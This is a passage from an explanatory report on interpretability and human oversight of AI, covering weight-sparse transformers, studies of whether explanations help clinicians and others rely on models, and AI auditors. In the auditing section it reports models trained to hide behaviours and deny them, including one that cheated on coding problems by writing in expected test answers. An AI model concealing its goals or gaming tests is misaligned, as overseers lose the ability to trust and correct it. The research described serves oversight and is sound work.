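Developers could also train a model so that its computation is easier to follow. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI described one way to do this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. A weight is one of the learned numbers that connect the parts of a network. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

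In an ordinary model with a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, each neuron takes all 4,096 as input. If only one weight in 1,000 remained, it would take about four. A network with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many neurons, because every later neuron that used the concept would have to connect to all of them. Training therefore favours neurons with a single clear role. Limiting the weights this way changes the model, whereas a sparse autoencoder leaves it unchanged.

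The researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them simple tasks. They removed as many parts as possible while keeping performance on a task at a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

In one task, the model had to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. One neuron detected quotation marks, and another distinguished single marks from double ones. A later attention head used the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copied the second neuron's output to the end of the text.

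Such models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. For a given model size, removing more weights makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. Larger models offered a better trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For comparison, GPT-2 Small, from 2019, has 124 million parameters.

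Barez and colleagues list weight-sparse training as one of several ways to build interpretability into a model. Nanda and colleagues, writing shortly after OpenAI's study, saw some progress on weight-sparse models but no sign that they would become cheap enough to replace the largest models. OpenAI's researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned links that translate between the two sets of activations. If this worked at scale, developers could keep the capable model and trace the sparse one, but the results were preliminary. The clinic would also have to check that the sparse model followed the same steps as the model that marked the message.

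## Whether explanations help people oversee

Even a complete and faithful trace of the paracetamol decision would help the clinic only if the nurse made better decisions with it. An explanation helps if overseers who have it accept more of the model's correct decisions and overrule more of its wrong ones. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) calls the ability to do both "appropriate reliance". Over-reliance means accepting wrong output.

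### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose the clinic's model marks 100 messages and gets 80 right. The clinic then adds a fluent paragraph of reasons to every mark:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct marks the nurse accepts (of 80) | 68 | 72 |
| Wrong marks the nurse overrules (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Messages on which the nurse agrees with the model | 76 | 86 |
| Messages on which the nurse's final decision is right | 80 | 78 |

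With explanations, the nurse agrees with the model more often but makes more mistakes. Suppose the explanations had the same effect on how often the nurse accepts right and wrong marks from a better model. They would then raise overall accuracy once the model was right more than about 86% of the time. But the nurse would still catch only half as many of the wrong marks as without explanations, and some of the missed ones might be overdoses. A study therefore needs to report the acceptance rates for right and wrong marks separately.

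Trust is a poor substitute for these measurements. In a human study of concept-based models, *Clarity* (2026) found that people did not trust more accurate models more, and the trend was slightly negative. People may also misjudge how much they rely on AI. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites earlier work in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but followed it anyway.

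The same goes for satisfaction and the feeling of understanding. In *Position*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 150 people, and over half rated truthful explanations essential or very desirable in high-stakes uses. That is a good reason to provide such explanations, but it doesn't show that they improve people's decisions. They also cite an estimate that researchers have tested fewer than 1% of explanation methods for human understanding.

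### People working with named concepts

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies run at Cardiff University with concept bottleneck models, which score an input on named concepts and decide from those scores. In one study, 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology judged whether each of 10 images showed a melanoma or a harmless growth. They saw the model's answer and its concept scores, and could move sliders to change the scores and see whether the answer changed. The model classified 70% of the images correctly.

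When the clinicians didn't use the sliders, they agreed with the model 82% of the time, so they probably accepted a fair number of wrong answers. When they did, they agreed with its original answer 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that the sliders helped clinicians match their trust to the model's accuracy. But clinicians may have used the sliders when they already doubted the answer, and using them made little difference to accuracy (78.6% against 78.0%).

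In the other study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. Just showing them the concepts, such as the total value of their cards, raised their accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one (p = 0.042 for the two models combined). Among players who could change the concepts, those who made changes agreed with the model more often but were not significantly more accurate than those who made none. In both studies, people's changes often made the concept scores more accurate without improving the model's answer. Furby and colleagues suspect that the models weighted the concepts differently than people would.

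In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), Bogani, Debole and colleagues criticise the Cardiff studies for having only 13 people in each blackjack group and for using continuous sliders for yes-or-no concepts. Their own two studies had 705 participants, who judged whether emails were fraudulent or told two species of sparrow apart. The model was right on 8 of each person's 10 items.

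| What people saw | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No AI support | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

Showing people concepts never gave a significant overall gain over showing them only the model's answer. But a fixed list of concepts did help on emails that the model had got wrong. People who saw the list were right about these 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

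About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. The rest were 86% accurate on sparrows, and their advantage over the answer-only group was only just statistically significant. They may simply have been more careful people, although leaving out participants who never changed the concepts made no difference for emails. The people who did change the concepts on sparrows were the most accurate, and they rated the model slightly lower than the answer-only group did when asked whether it could outperform a novice.

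### Clinicians and a biased model

In an earlier experiment, published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. They gave clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with AI predictions. Some of the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to see the predictions with or without explanations, which highlighted parts of an image.

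Clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their unaided level when they used the normal model with its explanations, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). With the biased model and no explanations, it fell 11.3 points below that level. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which gives the number of clinicians as 457, reports a fall of 9.1 points when the biased predictions came with explanations. The difference between the two falls was too small to show that the explanations had helped.

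The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that these explanations exposed the problem by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A highlighted area shows which part of the image the model used, but the clinician still has to work out what the model detected there and whether it should affect the prediction. A written explanation such as "the prediction depended on signs of age" might work better, but the experiment didn't test one.

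### Newer results and the role of experience

More recent experiments have found similar limits. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in words raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations helped overall, but the study found no evidence that they helped people tell good advice from bad.

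In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 37.0% of answers right on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. After also seeing its explanation, they were more confident but got 48.8% right. The AI had historically been right about 76% of the time, so many participants would have done better by accepting its answers more often, but the explanations didn't correct this under-reliance.

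Experienced people seem better at resisting wrong advice, but they still follow it sometimes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In skin diagnosis, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that explanations increased over-reliance among lay people, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better. Other research has found that explanations help less experienced clinicians the most. Both findings make sense if beginners follow explained advice more readily, which helps them when the advice is right and harms them when it is wrong.

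### Whether internals help auditors

An auditor looks for faults in the model itself, so access to its internals might help an auditor more than it would help a nurse. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier game in which three of four human teams found an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. Four teams are too few to show how much any tool contributed, and a team can't repeat the test once it knows the answer.

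Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it. The auditor found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with an ordinary chat interface and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool has a helper model write many varied texts for the audited model to continue, and it doesn't use the audited model's internals.

Tools that read or changed activations raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on models that the researchers had trained more thoroughly to conceal their behaviour. The tools did help in some cases. For example, the auditor detected a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs when it had features from a sparse autoencoder, up from 1 of 16 without them. However, it detected the bias in 15 of 16 runs with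 either of two tools that didn't need access to the model's internals.

Sometimes a tool found relevant evidence and the auditor failed to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder listed a feature for the format of such problems, but the feature did not show what the model did with that concept. The auditor asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

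In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested an auditor on models closer to those used in clinics. They trained models to predict the outcome of a stroke from 25 facts about the patient and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as a risk factor whose effect was reversed. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could only submit invented patients and read the predictions. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A program written to look for these kinds of flaws found all 24.

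The AI auditor raised many other complaints, and 60% of those that Liu and Yang could check failed their test. Most of the complaints that failed described real but small effects, and the auditor nearly always listed the planted flaw first. Access to the weights added little on the two networks where they tried it, though neither had a planted flaw. The companion study *Computation, not weight access* (2026) found that AI auditors of simulated clinical networks did equally well without seeing the weights. This may not hold for a language model, because nobody can vary a patient's message as systematically as 25 numbers.

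AI assistance can also help human auditors. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), AI assistance raised the average share of attempts that exposed a failure from 4.0% to 14.2% among 71 people, although 35 of them exposed no failures with or without it. The assistance didn't involve the model's internals.

### Concepts against traced computation

No published experiment appears to have compared showing people a model's concepts with showing them how it combined those concepts. The closest test used AI predictors in place of people. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to follow hidden rules, such as approving a purchase if certain facts about a car were true. A predictor saw 10 of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the rest. These are the results for models that researchers had not trained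 to explain themselves:

| Information besides the 10 decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% |
| Relevance scores based on gradients | 79.7% |

The relevance scores mostly reflected whether a fact affected the decision. Several other tools mainly reflected which fact it was, whether or not the rule used it. This supports the argument that lists of concepts aren't enough. Circuit tracing was meant to go further, but it didn't help either, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that researchers need better ways of presenting its results.

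In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI predictors whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Three tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, didn't improve the predictions. The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the concept being edited and the behaviour. But when the edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoders' outputs described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of cases. The study didn't include attribution graphs.

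A direct test with people could use the earlier symptom and postcode models, which encode the same concepts but give them different weights. Researchers would randomly assign nurses to four groups:

- **Mark only.**
- **Mark and concepts.** For example, "The model detected danger and a southern postcode."
- **Mark and traced computation.** For example, "The southern postcode led to 'routine'. The danger had no effect."
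- **Mark and a false account.** This would be equally fluent but describe a rule the model doesn't follow.

The false account would show how much of any effect came from persuasive wording. The researchers would measure how often nurses accepted correct marks and overruled wrong ones, how long they took, and how well they predicted the model's marks on new messages. Detecting a rise in overruling from 40% to 50% would take about 385 decisions on wrong marks in each group. If each nurse saw 10 wrong marks, each group would need at least 39 nurses, and probably more because decisions by the same nurse tend to be similar.

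The traced account should help the most, since the list of concepts is the same for both models. But the clinicians in the JAMA experiment were shown evidence of the model's bias and still didn't benefit, so this prediction could easily be wrong.

### When an explanation is worse than none

A persuasive explanation can do harm if it sounds equally good for right and wrong marks. Suppose the nurse knows the model is right 80% of the time. If every mark comes with a convincing reason, that reason is no evidence that the mark is correct, so the nurse's confidence should stay at 80%. But if the nurse assumes that only 30% of wrong marks would come with a convincing reason, their confidence rises to 93% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3)). The nurse may then skip a check that would have caught the overdose. Without the explanation, the nurse would have had more reason to read the message carefully.

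Zhong and colleagues tested false explanations on their AI predictors. When models explained their true rules, predictors that read the explanations were 81.8% accurate, compared with 73.0% for predictors that saw only the decisions. When models confidently described a false rule, predictors that read the explanations were 73.1% accurate, compared with 75.0% for those that didn't. That drop could be due to chance, but the predictors named facts from the false rule more often than chance would explain. People might be more or less easily misled than these AI predictors.

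### Training and presentation

Warning people about AI errors may not be enough to stop them from relying on AI too much. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites a 2026 study by Qazi and colleagues in which training in AI literacy did not eliminate over-reliance in diagnosis. It also reports that designs which make people think before accepting advice can help, though they make a system less pleasant to use. *Show me the evidence* (2026) contrasts such designs, which direct people to the evidence, with explanations of the system and its certainty.

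The clinic could, for example, have the nurse record a mark before seeing the model's. This would slow the morning check, so it may be practical only for a sample of messages or for those the model marks "routine" even though a probe detects danger.

The form of an explanation matters too. In a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues, radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the case than with ones that compared it to typical examples. Bogani and colleagues recommend using concepts that people can easily check. "The patient reports taking 20 tablets" is easier to check than "danger", because the nurse can compare it with the message in a few seconds.
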